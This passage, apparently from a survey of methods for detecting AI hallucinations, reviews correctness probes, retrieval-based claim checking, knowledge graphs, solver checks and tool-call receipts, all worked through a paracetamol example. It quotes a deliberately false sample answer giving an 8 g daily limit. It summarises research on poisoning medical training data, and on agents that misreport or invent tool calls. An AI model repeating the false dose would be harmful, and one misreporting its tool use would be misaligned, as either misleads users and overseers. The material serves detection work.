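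Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested another possibility, that probes track the model's own judgement of its answer. That judgement usually agrees with the facts, so Lu looked for cases where the two conflicted. Lu had four models answer maths and film questions, then used a separate prompt to ask each model whether its answer was correct. Lu compared correct answers that the model judged wrong with wrong answers that it judged correct, using activations recorded before the model received the second prompt.

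Lu trained a simple probe only on correctness labels from one of two subjects and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above the correct ones. Lu deliberately chose these conflicts, in models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results don't show how often such conflicts occur. They also seem to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding, described in *Not One Belief*, that the direction an accuracy probe uses is almost unrelated to the one behind a model's stated confidence. The two findings may be compatible, since a yes-or-no judgement and a stated level of confidence are different measurements.

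Much of the dispute is probably due to training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail even when the truth is still recoverable from the activations, because its training examples couldn't separate truth from the answer the model had been told to give. Using only two labels causes another problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models on statements that were true, false or neither, and found that probes trained on last-token activations from only true and false statements were less accurate and generalised less well. Such a probe has no suitable label for a claim about a drug that doesn't exist.

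A company testing a probe for its health assistant should therefore include wrong answers about familiar drugs and correct answers about rare ones. The paracetamol error would be a hard case, because a model that answers "8 g" may well be recalling the real limit of eight tablets but writing grams instead of tablets.

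## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Probes and uncertainty scores depend on what a model has learned, so they can miss an error that the model learned well. A fact-checking system instead looks for evidence outside the model. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web or a reference collection for each one, and has a verifier decide whether the results support the claim.

Suppose the health assistant gives this answer:

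The following sample AI output contains a false and dangerous claim, since the usual maximum dose of paracetamol for healthy adults is 4 g a day, not 8 g: "Paracetamol is usually gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen. Healthy adults can take up to 8 g of it a day, in doses at least four hours apart. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need less. Most people find the tablets easy to swallow."

The daily limit is wrong, because it should be 4 g. The other medical statements are correct.

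### Splitting the answer into claims

A language model usually does the splitting. It might produce this list:

1. Paracetamol is usually gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen.
2. Healthy adults can take up to 8 g of it a day.
3. Doses should be at least four hours apart.
4. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need less.
5. Most people find the tablets easy to swallow.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how models split sentences too finely or change their meaning. A model that splits too finely might add "Adults can take paracetamol" and "Paracetamol has a daily limit". Both are true but trivial, and they would make the answer look more accurate than it is. Even dropping "may" from claim 4 can change its meaning, and a verifier could then reject a statement that was correct in the original.

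Methods also differ greatly in how many claims they produce. When Wang and colleagues ran two methods from 2024 on the same long responses, SAFE produced an average of 94 claims per response and VeriScore 34. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that how a method splits a response into claims changes the denominator of the final score. Scores from methods with different splitting rules are therefore not interchangeable.

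### Restoring context and choosing what to check

It's unclear what "it" refers to in claim 2, so searching for the claim as written would be useless. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes how SAFE has a model rewrite each claim to make sense on its own. This rewrite can introduce an error. If the assistant had correctly written 4 g, but the model replaced "it" with "ibuprofen", the system would flag a dangerous dose of ibuprofen that the assistant never recommended. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore takes the surrounding sentences into account while extracting claims, which helps it avoid a separate rewriting step.

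The system then drops claims that aren't worth checking, such as claim 5. Filters of this kind often remove too much. The same paper cites VeriScore's developers, who criticize SAFE's relevance filter for discarding many verifiable claims. In *RAVE* (2025), which tested GPT-4o on political statements that seldom named specific entities, the baseline methods tended to label claims "not verifiable" and missed many verifiable ones, though they were usually right when they called a claim verifiable.

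*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that separates general medical facts from statements about an individual patient. For questions about a particular patient, the system automatically treats patient-specific statements as unverifiable, since no guideline contains that patient's data. Such a filter might let "You can take up to 8 g a day" through without checking the dose, because the word "you" could make a general claim look patient-specific.

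Some systems, such as the 2025 method FIRE, search only when the model is unsure (*MAD-Fact*, 2025). This saves searches, but a model that had firmly learned the 8 g limit would never look it up. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that also skips searches when it is confident. Its verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. High confidence was a reasonable sign that a verdict was right, but about one in seven high-confidence verdicts was still wrong.

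Human fact-checkers often choose which claims to check based on potential harm, as Schlichtkrull notes. A health company could do the same and look up every dose its model gives, however confident the model is.

### Finding the evidence

Many systems combine sparse retrieval, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, with dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Either can miss the relevant passage. For example, a search for "paracetamol 8 g" might return pages about overdoses instead of the page with the answer, which gives the limit in tablets.

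*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy depends on this stage. It used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to check 293 claims from three public test sets against two kinds of evidence collection. The small collections held only evidence that human annotators had selected. The full ones held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the news and social media, thousands of archived web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections.

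Letting the model plan its own searches didn't recover the lost accuracy. With the small collections, the more elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain, which is unsurprising because a single search already found the complete evidence for almost every claim. But they also failed to restore accuracy with the full collections, where there was much more room for improvement.

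Retrieving more text can make a verifier catch fewer unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. It caught 16.1% of unsupported sentences when given 10 search snippets per sentence, 10.9% when given 20, and 8.9% when given extracts from full web pages. Adding a second search aimed only at the parts that remained uncertain raised the figure for 10 snippets to 52.0%, but it also reduced the share of supported sentences that the verifier accepted from 94.5% to 88.9%.

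### Judging each claim

The verifier compares the claim with the retrieved passages and usually labels it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". If the claim allows 8 g a day and the passage allows eight 500 mg tablets a day, the verifier has to calculate that the tablets total 4 g to detect the error. A verifier that only matched "eight" with "8" would accept the claim.

A model can reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. One claim in the test by Pavlíček and colleagues was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The system found a sentence that refutes this, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the verdict it entered was "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a consistency rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

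With the small collections, the system gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that should have received a definite verdict. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained in 15 of these 33 cases, and consistency rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. A company that saw only the final labels might pay for a better search engine, which would not fix these errors.

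Repeating the check can also change the result. When the researchers sent the model the same 293 requests again, with randomness switched off, 20 verdicts changed.

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the verdicts with a simple fraction:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

For the paracetamol answer, a system that drops claim 5 and judges the others correctly finds three of four claims supported and scores the answer 0.75. If the splitting model had added the two trivial claims, the score would be 5/6, or 0.83, but the answer would be just as dangerous. An answer with 24 correct claims and the 8 g limit would score 0.96. A health company needs the verdict on each claim, because an average gives a potentially fatal dose the same weight as a remark about the stomach.

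FActScore also doesn't reward completeness, so an answer with one correct claim scores 1. Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024, when they introduced SAFE together with a measure called F1 at K. K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

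Recall here measures how complete the answer is, not how many errors a detector finds. With 20 supported claims, 5 unsupported claims and K = 40, precision is 20/25 = 0.8 and recall is 20/40 = 0.5. F1 at K is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62. If the reader wanted only 20 claims (K = 20), recall would be 1 and F1 at K for the same answer would be about 0.89.

SAFE checks each claim with up to five rounds of Google Search. *MAD-Fact* reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers 72% of the time and was judged correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. Those figures helped make SAFE a standard baseline, but they combine supported and unsupported claims, so they don't show how many unsupported claims it catches.

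### Successors to FActScore and SAFE

Zheng and colleagues compared several generations of these systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long responses with human labels. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and one other.

| Method | Year | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per response |
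|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 2023 | 64.6% | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| SAFE | 2024 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 2024 | 60.9% | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| FIRE | 2025 | 69.3% | 48.1% | 37.7 |
| VeriFastScore | 2025 | 65.0% | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 2026 | 72.2% | 42.1% | 0 |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 74.1% | 35.9% | 3.1 |

EAVer, the researchers' own system, was the most accurate and used the fewest searches of any system that searched. It is a single trained model that groups related claims, judges a group without searching when its confidence is high, and otherwise searches one or more times. It keeps short notes on what it finds, so one search can serve several claims. SAFE handles claims separately and can need up to 13 model and search calls for a single claim.

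Even EAVer accepted more than a third of unsupported claims. The real figure could be higher, because the comparison covers only claims that the system extracted in a form close enough to the human version, so false claims that a method never extracts don't count against it. The baselines also need checking, because FIRE's results on the paper's other benchmark match SAFE's almost to the second decimal, which is odd for two methods that search so differently.

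Claude Opus 4.8 came within two points of EAVer without searching. For well-known facts, a strong model's memory may therefore be nearly as useful as a search, though this is less likely for a tax threshold that changed after training.

ElementCheck keeps each sentence whole instead of splitting it, and maps which pairs of entities, such as a person and a discovery, the sentence links. It judges simple sentences directly. Only in complicated sentences does it check each link separately, and it runs a new search for any link that remains uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck used 26 model calls, 21 searches and about 25,000 tokens per response, compared with 125 calls, 94 searches and about 59,000 tokens for SAFE.

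ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences) averaged 64.8% over three benchmarks. SAFE averaged 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a much larger Qwen3 model, ElementCheck reached 70.4%. Its advantage over VeriScore is less clear. On sentences that both methods had judged, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, which is about the same. ElementCheck did better only when the test also required distinguishing refuted sentences from those without enough evidence.

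### Checking an answer against a supplied document

A simpler system skips the search. It gives the verifier the answer and a document, such as the file the assistant used, and asks whether the document supports the answer. This needs as little as one model call, and it can catch an assistant that misreads its source or adds details that aren't in it.

It can't catch an error in the document. If the medicines file says 8 g, an answer of 8 g is supported and passes.

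The company also has to define "supported". An answer that gives the correct 4 g limit but omits the advice for light adults is incomplete, even though the reference contradicts nothing in it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) notes that a judge working from supplied evidence must apply a definition of completeness.

The small collections used by Pavlíček and colleagues come close to this set-up, because almost all the relevant evidence reached the verifier. Accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary claims based on Wikipedia and 74.2% on claims written to confuse fact-checkers. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since each set was balanced across three verdicts. The model was small, and the researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a larger verifier would do on new material.

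A sentence that passes a support check can still do harm. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* that adding one true, source-supported sentence can change a model's decision from correct to wrong.

### Results on real-world claims

AVeriTeC is the main benchmark for claims that people have made in public. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). A system must label each one as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

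Schlichtkrull's figure of 60–65% for the best systems refers to a 2024 competition. Other figures differ because they measure different things. *ClaimCheck* lists verdict accuracies of 72.4% for InFact and 75.2% for HerO on the 500-claim development set. Those percentages count a correct verdict even if the system found poor evidence for it.

The 2025 competition was stricter. As *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, a correct verdict counted only if its evidence passed a quality threshold, and systems had to check each claim in under a minute. The winner scored 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's report. Because the measure had changed, this score doesn't show that systems had become worse. One entry, EFC, scored 0.49 on the older measure, above the winner's 0.41, but only 0.20 on the new one, perhaps because it often reached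 the right verdict without finding good evidence.

In the 2026 test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the small model got 65.0% of 100 AVeriTeC claims right when it received the annotators' evidence. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, because two thirds of the claims were false. The model did better on average accuracy across the four verdicts, scoring 57.6% compared with 25% for the constant answer. Without the consistency rules, it would have got 71% of the claims right.

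Accuracy fell sharply when the model had to search the archived web pages. The archive was missing at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, so part of the drop came from gaps in the archive.

A related competition in 2026 used claims that combine images and text. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports a winning score of 0.5455, compared with 0.1136 for a baseline. The task is different, so the score doesn't measure progress since 2025.

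These benchmarks also make the job harder than it sometimes is in practice. Misleading claims often recur, and Schlichtkrull notes that looking for an existing fact-check is very effective. Researchers treat this as cheating because a new claim has no fact-check yet. For many claims, a health company can search an official guideline, which is an even better resource.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

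Masimov and colleagues tested that favourable case. They wrote 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, 100 of them about realistic patients, and turned the guidelines into 627 records that they checked by hand. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with the five best-matching guideline passages. If GPT-4.1-mini classified a claim as refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times.

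The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines. One kept tables whole, and another split them into individual recommendations. The other two also split the tables, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only the relevant section of it. They ran each method three times, which produced 1,920 checked answers. The verifier's first pass refuted 606 claims, counting repeats, and the researchers audited all of them.

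| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Difference between sources: another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

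Precision was therefore just under half. It ranged from 44.7% when the search kept tables whole to 50.6% when it covered only the relevant section. A company that also wanted to catch outdated advice might count the version mismatches as useful flags, which would raise overall precision to 53%.

Grouping repeats of the same claim left 160 distinct claims, 59 of them true hallucinations. Most were near misses:

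- 25 had a wrong number, such as a dose or a cut-off for treatment.
- 14 changed the strength or direction of advice, for example from "should be considered" to "is recommended".
- 8 gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence.
- 6 applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients.
- 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain, which an exact lookup could catch.

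Claims flagged under all four search methods were more likely to be real errors:

| Search methods that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 31 | 56.4% |

Agreement between the methods is useful for deciding which claims a doctor should review first. But 44% of the claims that all four methods flagged were not true hallucinations. The same model judged every claim, so it could repeat a misunderstanding whichever passages it received.

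Each single run found only 35.6–41.2% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs of one search method together found 71–80%. These percentages leave out errors that no run flagged. To estimate how many there were, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7–6.7%).

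The verifier had accepted 14,274 claims, so a 3.2% error rate means it missed about 452 errors. It caught 284, which makes its overall recall roughly 39%. The interval is wide, so recall could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

The missed errors also affect the paper's most encouraging result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. This figure counts only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. It excludes errors that the verifier accepted throughout, so the true share is probably a good deal higher.

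Automatic correction fully fixed 38 of the 59 hallucinations, but it also turned 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted into errors. Of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier was still flagging in the final answers, 17 came from the corrections. For a medical assistant, it would be safer to show flagged claims to a person than to let a model rewrite them without human review.

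A stronger verifier helped only partly. GPT-5.4 re-examined the 606 flags and upheld 234 of the 284 that the audit had classed as true hallucinations, but it also upheld 113 of the 235 that the audit had classed as verifier errors. Either both models made the same mistakes or some of the audit's labels are wrong. The second possibility is worth considering because the doctor confirmed the claims labelled as hallucinations, but the paper describes no such check for those labelled as verifier errors. If some of those labels are wrong, precision was higher than reported. The audit also relied on a single doctor and on models from one company.

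GPT-5.4's disagreement was more informative for accepted claims. The doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, compared with 2 of the other 89. Extra checks like this are cheap. One run of the system cost less than two cents per question, and the whole project, including constructing the questions, cost $51.82.

All five errors the doctor found were small deviations from the guideline. Two answers, for instance, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program comparing numbers and recommendation wording directly with the guideline would have caught four of the five.

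## Checking against structured records and formal rules

Masimov and colleagues suggest comparing a number in an answer with a number in a guideline, which doesn't require judging whether a passage supports a claim. The record already specifies what is allowed, so a program can test the claim almost as it would test code. Most of the difficulty is in turning a sentence into values the program can compare.

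### Looking up identifiers

In the simplest check, a program takes an identifier from the text, such as a drug code or a case number, and searches a database for it. If the database has an entry, the program compares it with the other details in the text. A legal citation, for example, usually names the parties and gives the volume and page of a law report. The program can fetch the case at that page and compare the names. An invented case fails the check if the page holds a different case or doesn't exist.

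A program can check some identifiers without a database. Publishers calculate the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN from the other twelve, so a program can reject most mistyped ISBNs by recalculating that digit. A number invented at random would still pass about one time in ten.

Checking a database can also reveal what a model missed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a comparison between GPT-4 and three drug-interaction databases on real patients' medication lists. The standard method, which used the databases, identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, and GPT-4 identified 80. For one type of heart-rhythm risk, the counts were 85 and 8. Newer models may well do better. GPT-4's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same query, whereas a lookup in an unchanged database returns the same result each time.

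### Invented academic references

Chen and colleagues, whose probes for citation errors appeared earlier, needed to label 108,000 references that nine models had written from memory on computer science topics. They did this mostly by lookup:

1. If the reference has a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, search for it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work.
2. Otherwise, take the ten best title matches and choose one by its title, first author and year.
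3. Compare the fields and label the reference "supported", "partial" or "unsupported".
4. If the label is "partial" or "unsupported", have GPT-5.4-mini search the web, and change the label if the evidence clearly calls for it.

The web search is meant to catch false alarms. A citation to a real paper looks invented if OpenAlex hasn't indexed the paper yet, and partly wrong if the model cites the preprint but OpenAlex lists the published version.

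Two experts agreed with the final labels in 93% of 200 sampled cases. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors, and it comes from a set in which almost every reference contained an error. No model got more than 10.5% of its references completely right, so a checker that rejected every reference as not completely correct would also have been right about nine times in ten. In a careful author's bibliography, where nearly all the references are real, gaps in the catalogue could easily cause more flags than actual errors.

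A checker also needs to compare every field of a reference. When the researchers asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3–13% of them and the title right in 11–40%. Searching for the title alone would therefore pass many references with the wrong authors. People miss such errors too. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

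Even a perfect match shows only that the cited publication exists. An answer could cite the NHS's real page on paracetamol for a daily limit of 8 g, and the citation would pass the lookup even though the page gives the limit as 4 g. To catch this error, a verifier has to read the page and judge whether it supports the claim.

### Ranges, units and the 4 g limit

A range check compares a value with the limits in a record. To check the sentence "A healthy adult may take 8 g of paracetamol a day" (wrong; the limit is 4 g), a program first extracts five things:

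- Drug: paracetamol
- Population: healthy adult
- Quantity: 8
- Unit: g
- Period: one day

It then finds the limit for that drug and population, converts the units if necessary, and tests whether

amount per dose × doses per day ≤ 4 g.

Since 8 is more than 4, the program flags the sentence. The same rule works for doses given in tablets, if the program knows their strength, and for advice that doesn't state a daily total. For example, "Take 1 g every four hours" allows six doses in 24 hours, or 6 g, which is over the limit.

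The arithmetic is trivial, but the extraction can easily go wrong. The sentences in this table are invented, and the first three contain unsafe or incomplete advice.

| Sentence | Values extracted | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults may take 8 g a day." | 8 g, one day, adult | Flag | Flag |
| "Adults may take 1 g eight times a day." | 1 g, adult | Pass | Flag: the total is 8 g |
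| "An adult who weighs 45 kg may take 4 g a day." | 4 g, one day, adult | Pass | Flag for review: a light adult may need less |
| "Never take 8 g in a day." | 8 g, one day | Flag | Pass: the warning is correct |

In the second row, the program dropped "eight times a day" and compared a single dose with a daily limit. Giving no verdict would be safer when the time period is missing. In the third row, it dropped the patient's weight, so it applied the general limit to someone who may need a lower one. In the last row, it missed the word "never".

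Abbreviations and units cause similar mistakes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that "OD" means "once daily" in the UK but "right eye" in North America, so a program that picks the wrong meaning loses the frequency of the dose. Laboratories in the US report HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, as a percentage, while those in the UK use mmol/mol. A result of 48 mmol/mol is about 6.5%. A range check can flag an answer of "48%" as implausible, but it can't detect a wrong value that falls within the normal range.

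The test also has to match the type of claim. "The maximum is 2 g a day" would pass the paracetamol rule because 2 is less than 4, but it misstates the general limit. When a claim states a maximum, the program should test whether that number equals the limit in the rule.

### Screening text against a knowledge graph

Many medical claims contain no number. A knowledge graph can store some of them as triples, each linking two entities by a relation, such as (paracetamol, treats, headache).

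Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a screen of this kind in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone Health, where the team works, identifies the dataset as the Pile and reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That would be 1 million tokens in a training set of 100 billion. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8%.

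The most popular open benchmarks for medical models didn't detect poisoned models. They mostly test knowledge and reasoning with fixed questions, and don't check a model's free text for misinformation. If 3 of 1,000 questions concern a poisoned topic, a model that gets all three wrong loses only 0.3 percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation.

The researchers' screen uses an algorithm that recognises medical terms in a model's output and compares the phrases containing them with a validated biomedical graph, according to TechSpot. AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company, adds that the screen flags phrases with no match. The screen needs no access to the model's weights or training data and runs on consumer hardware.

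The screen's recall was 91.9%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3% and an F1 of 85.7%, but that F1 and recall imply a precision of 80.3%, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Either way, nearly one flag in five was wrong. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless passages, the screen must have flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The recall was measured on a simulated attack and may differ for ordinary mistakes.

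*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a system that scores each claim instead of only looking for a match. GPT-4o extracts the claims as triples. FAITH then finds their entities in the Unified Medical Language System, a graph with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships, and follows the shortest path between them.

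If the entities are directly linked, the score is S × u. S measures how similar the relation in the graph is to the one in the claim, which matters because a drug can be linked to a disease as a treatment or as something to avoid. The value u measures how closely the two relations tend to occur together. If the path passes through one other entity, the score is

S / (e^(100 × PR) / u₁ + 1 / u₂),

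where S is now the average similarity over both links, u₁ and u₂ are the values for each link, and PR is the middle entity's PageRank, which is higher for well-connected entities. Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A path through an obscure entity with a PageRank near 0 scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, and one through a very general entity with a PageRank of 0.01 scores 0.8 / 3.72, or about 0.22. A general entity such as "disease" connects to so many others that a path through it is weak evidence.

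The researchers recruited 20 UK clinicians to rate answers to 16 questions. FAITH's scores had a 0.70 correlation with their ratings, higher than any other method tested. For each answer they rated below full marks for factuality, the clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim. FAITH identified these claims with 0.65 precision and 0.59 recall. In 83.6% of these answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, which is useful for a reviewer but less impressive if an answer contains only eight or ten claims.

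The two systems treat missing entries in opposite ways. If Alber and colleagues' screen flags every phrase without a match, it will flag correct statements about a drug too new to be in the graph. FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match the entities, and leaves it out of the answer's average score. That avoids the false alarm, but an answer could score well because its most dangerous claim was left out. The 8 g claim might be unverifiable in this way, since a graph of drugs and diseases may have no entity for a maximum daily dose.

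### Translating rules into logic

Some rules combine several conditions. A tax relief, for example, may depend on income, age and residence. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, can check every condition at once.

Amazon Web Services sells a product based on this method, and its *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains how the product works. A customer uploads a document, a language model extracts variables and rules from it, and the customer reviews and tests them. When the customer's chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and the product checks them against the rules.

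Let *d* be the daily dose in grams, and suppose the rule for healthy adults is that a dose is permitted exactly when *d* ≤ 4. A solver could then check two answers like this:

- "8 g a day is permitted" gives *d* = 8 and "permitted". By the rule, 8 ≤ 4, which is impossible, so the answer contradicts the policy.
- "3 g a day is permitted" gives *d* = 3 and "permitted". The solver tries the opposite, *d* = 3 and "not permitted". By the rule, 3 > 4, which is also impossible, so the answer follows from the policy.

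A sound solver proves only what follows from the statements it receives. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers adhere to the customer's rules and domain knowledge. That guarantee is reasonable for the solver but doesn't cover the translation. If the model translates "1 g eight times a day" as *d* = 1, the solver will correctly prove that 1 g is permitted, and the product will approve advice to take 8 g. If 5 in 100 translations are wrong, up to 5 in 100 verdicts can be wrong even when the solver makes no mistakes.

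AWS acknowledges this dependence in its documentation. The product gives each translation a confidence score between 0 and 1, and customers can adjust the minimum score for accepting a translation. The overview gives no measured error rate for the translations, so a company would have to measure it on its own questions.

Like any check against a supplied document, the product also inherits the document's errors. AWS reports how accurately the rules represent the uploaded document, but a rule that perfectly matched the faulty medicines file would still be *d* ≤ 8.

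A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a paracetamol policy without a variable for weight would approve 4 g for a 45 kg adult. The product only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block an answer.

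Researchers are still trying to make translation into a solver's input language more reliable. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes using a language model to generate questions and answers from a policy document and translate them into that language. The resulting examples are meant to improve translation, but they may contain errors too, because a translation can be valid code and still have the wrong meaning.

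*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) looks for ambiguity by translating the same medical device requirement several times. If the translations disagree, the wording probably allows more than one reading. Like semantic entropy, this method probably misses errors that the model makes every time. The system's solver also returns a concrete counterexample, which was the most useful feedback for correcting answers. For the paracetamol policy, a counterexample might be a 45 kg adult taking 4 g.

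Some advice translates poorly into formal rules. AWS notes that automated reasoning needs precise rules and can't handle ambiguous situations. For example, "may need a lower dose" is good advice for a light adult, but it contains no number for a solver to use.

### Comparing an agent's report with its tool calls

An agent can also look up the right record and then misreport it. Suppose the health assistant searches a drug database, receives the correct limit of 4 g, and tells the user the limit is 8 g. Comparing the answer with the search log would reveal the error.

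Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that logs tool calls. The software around the model runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model can't forge a receipt.

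The model then writes its answer and tags each claim with its type and the receipt it relies on. A checker compares each claim with its receipt. For "Alice sent three emails", it checks the count, and for "No emails matched", it checks that the number of results was zero. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the underlying emails exist.

Basu tested the system on a benchmark from the same paper. The benchmark contains 1,800 simulated scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which have an inserted error. The table shows the share of errors detected by NabaOS and by a simpler method that asks the model twice and flags differences.

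| Type of error | NabaOS | Asking twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
| Wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% | 41% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 52% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

NabaOS flagged 4% of the 600 scenarios without errors and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87.2%, so the 91% figure needs checking.

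The system missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, even though searching for a receipt is an exact operation. The misses probably come from the earlier step of linking a sentence to a receipt. Models followed the tagging instructions in only 85–92% of cases, depending on the model. The system treats an untagged answer as having no evidence, which is cautious but may discredit correct answers.

These results come from one author testing his own system on errors inserted by a fixed procedure. Basu warns that real errors may be subtler and that the receipts can miss a misleading paraphrase.

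Receipts also don't show whether the tool's output was true, so the system can label an answer copied from the faulty medicines file "Fully Verified". In Basu's test, 98.7% of claims with that label were correct, and most of the incorrect ones came from errors in the tool's output. A company whose tools return wrong data more often would see more incorrect claims with that label.

### Incomplete and outdated records

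Zhou and colleagues tested how much FAITH depends on its graph by damaging the graph. Performance fell both when they randomly deleted 20% of the entities and when they randomly added 20% more links. Checks against a dose table or a policy would have the same problem, because a wrong entry can lead a check to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Language models could fill the gaps by extracting facts from published papers, but different models extract different facts. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, researchers gave four models the same prompt and the same 9,978 abstracts on a type of cancer target. The models produced 140,462 triples, and the combined graph had 95,981 links. If all four had extracted the same facts, it would have had at most about 35,000. Some of the difference may come from naming the same thing in different ways,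 but a checker built from only one of these graphs would have that model's omissions and mistakes.

Records also need the dates on which each value applied. If a tax threshold rises from 10,000 to 12,000 in April, an answer of 10,000 in June is wrong for the current tax year but right for last year's return. The program must therefore extract the year from the question as well as the number from the answer. Court cases need a similar history, because a judgment stays in the database after a higher court overturns it. A program that checks only whether the case exists will pass a citation to law that no longer applies.

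## Finding falsehoods built into a model or its training data

A company that downloads an open model for its health assistant may want to check the model before anyone uses it. At that stage the company has only a file of several billion numbers and perhaps a description of the training data, so there are no answers to compare with a dose table.

### PoisonGPT

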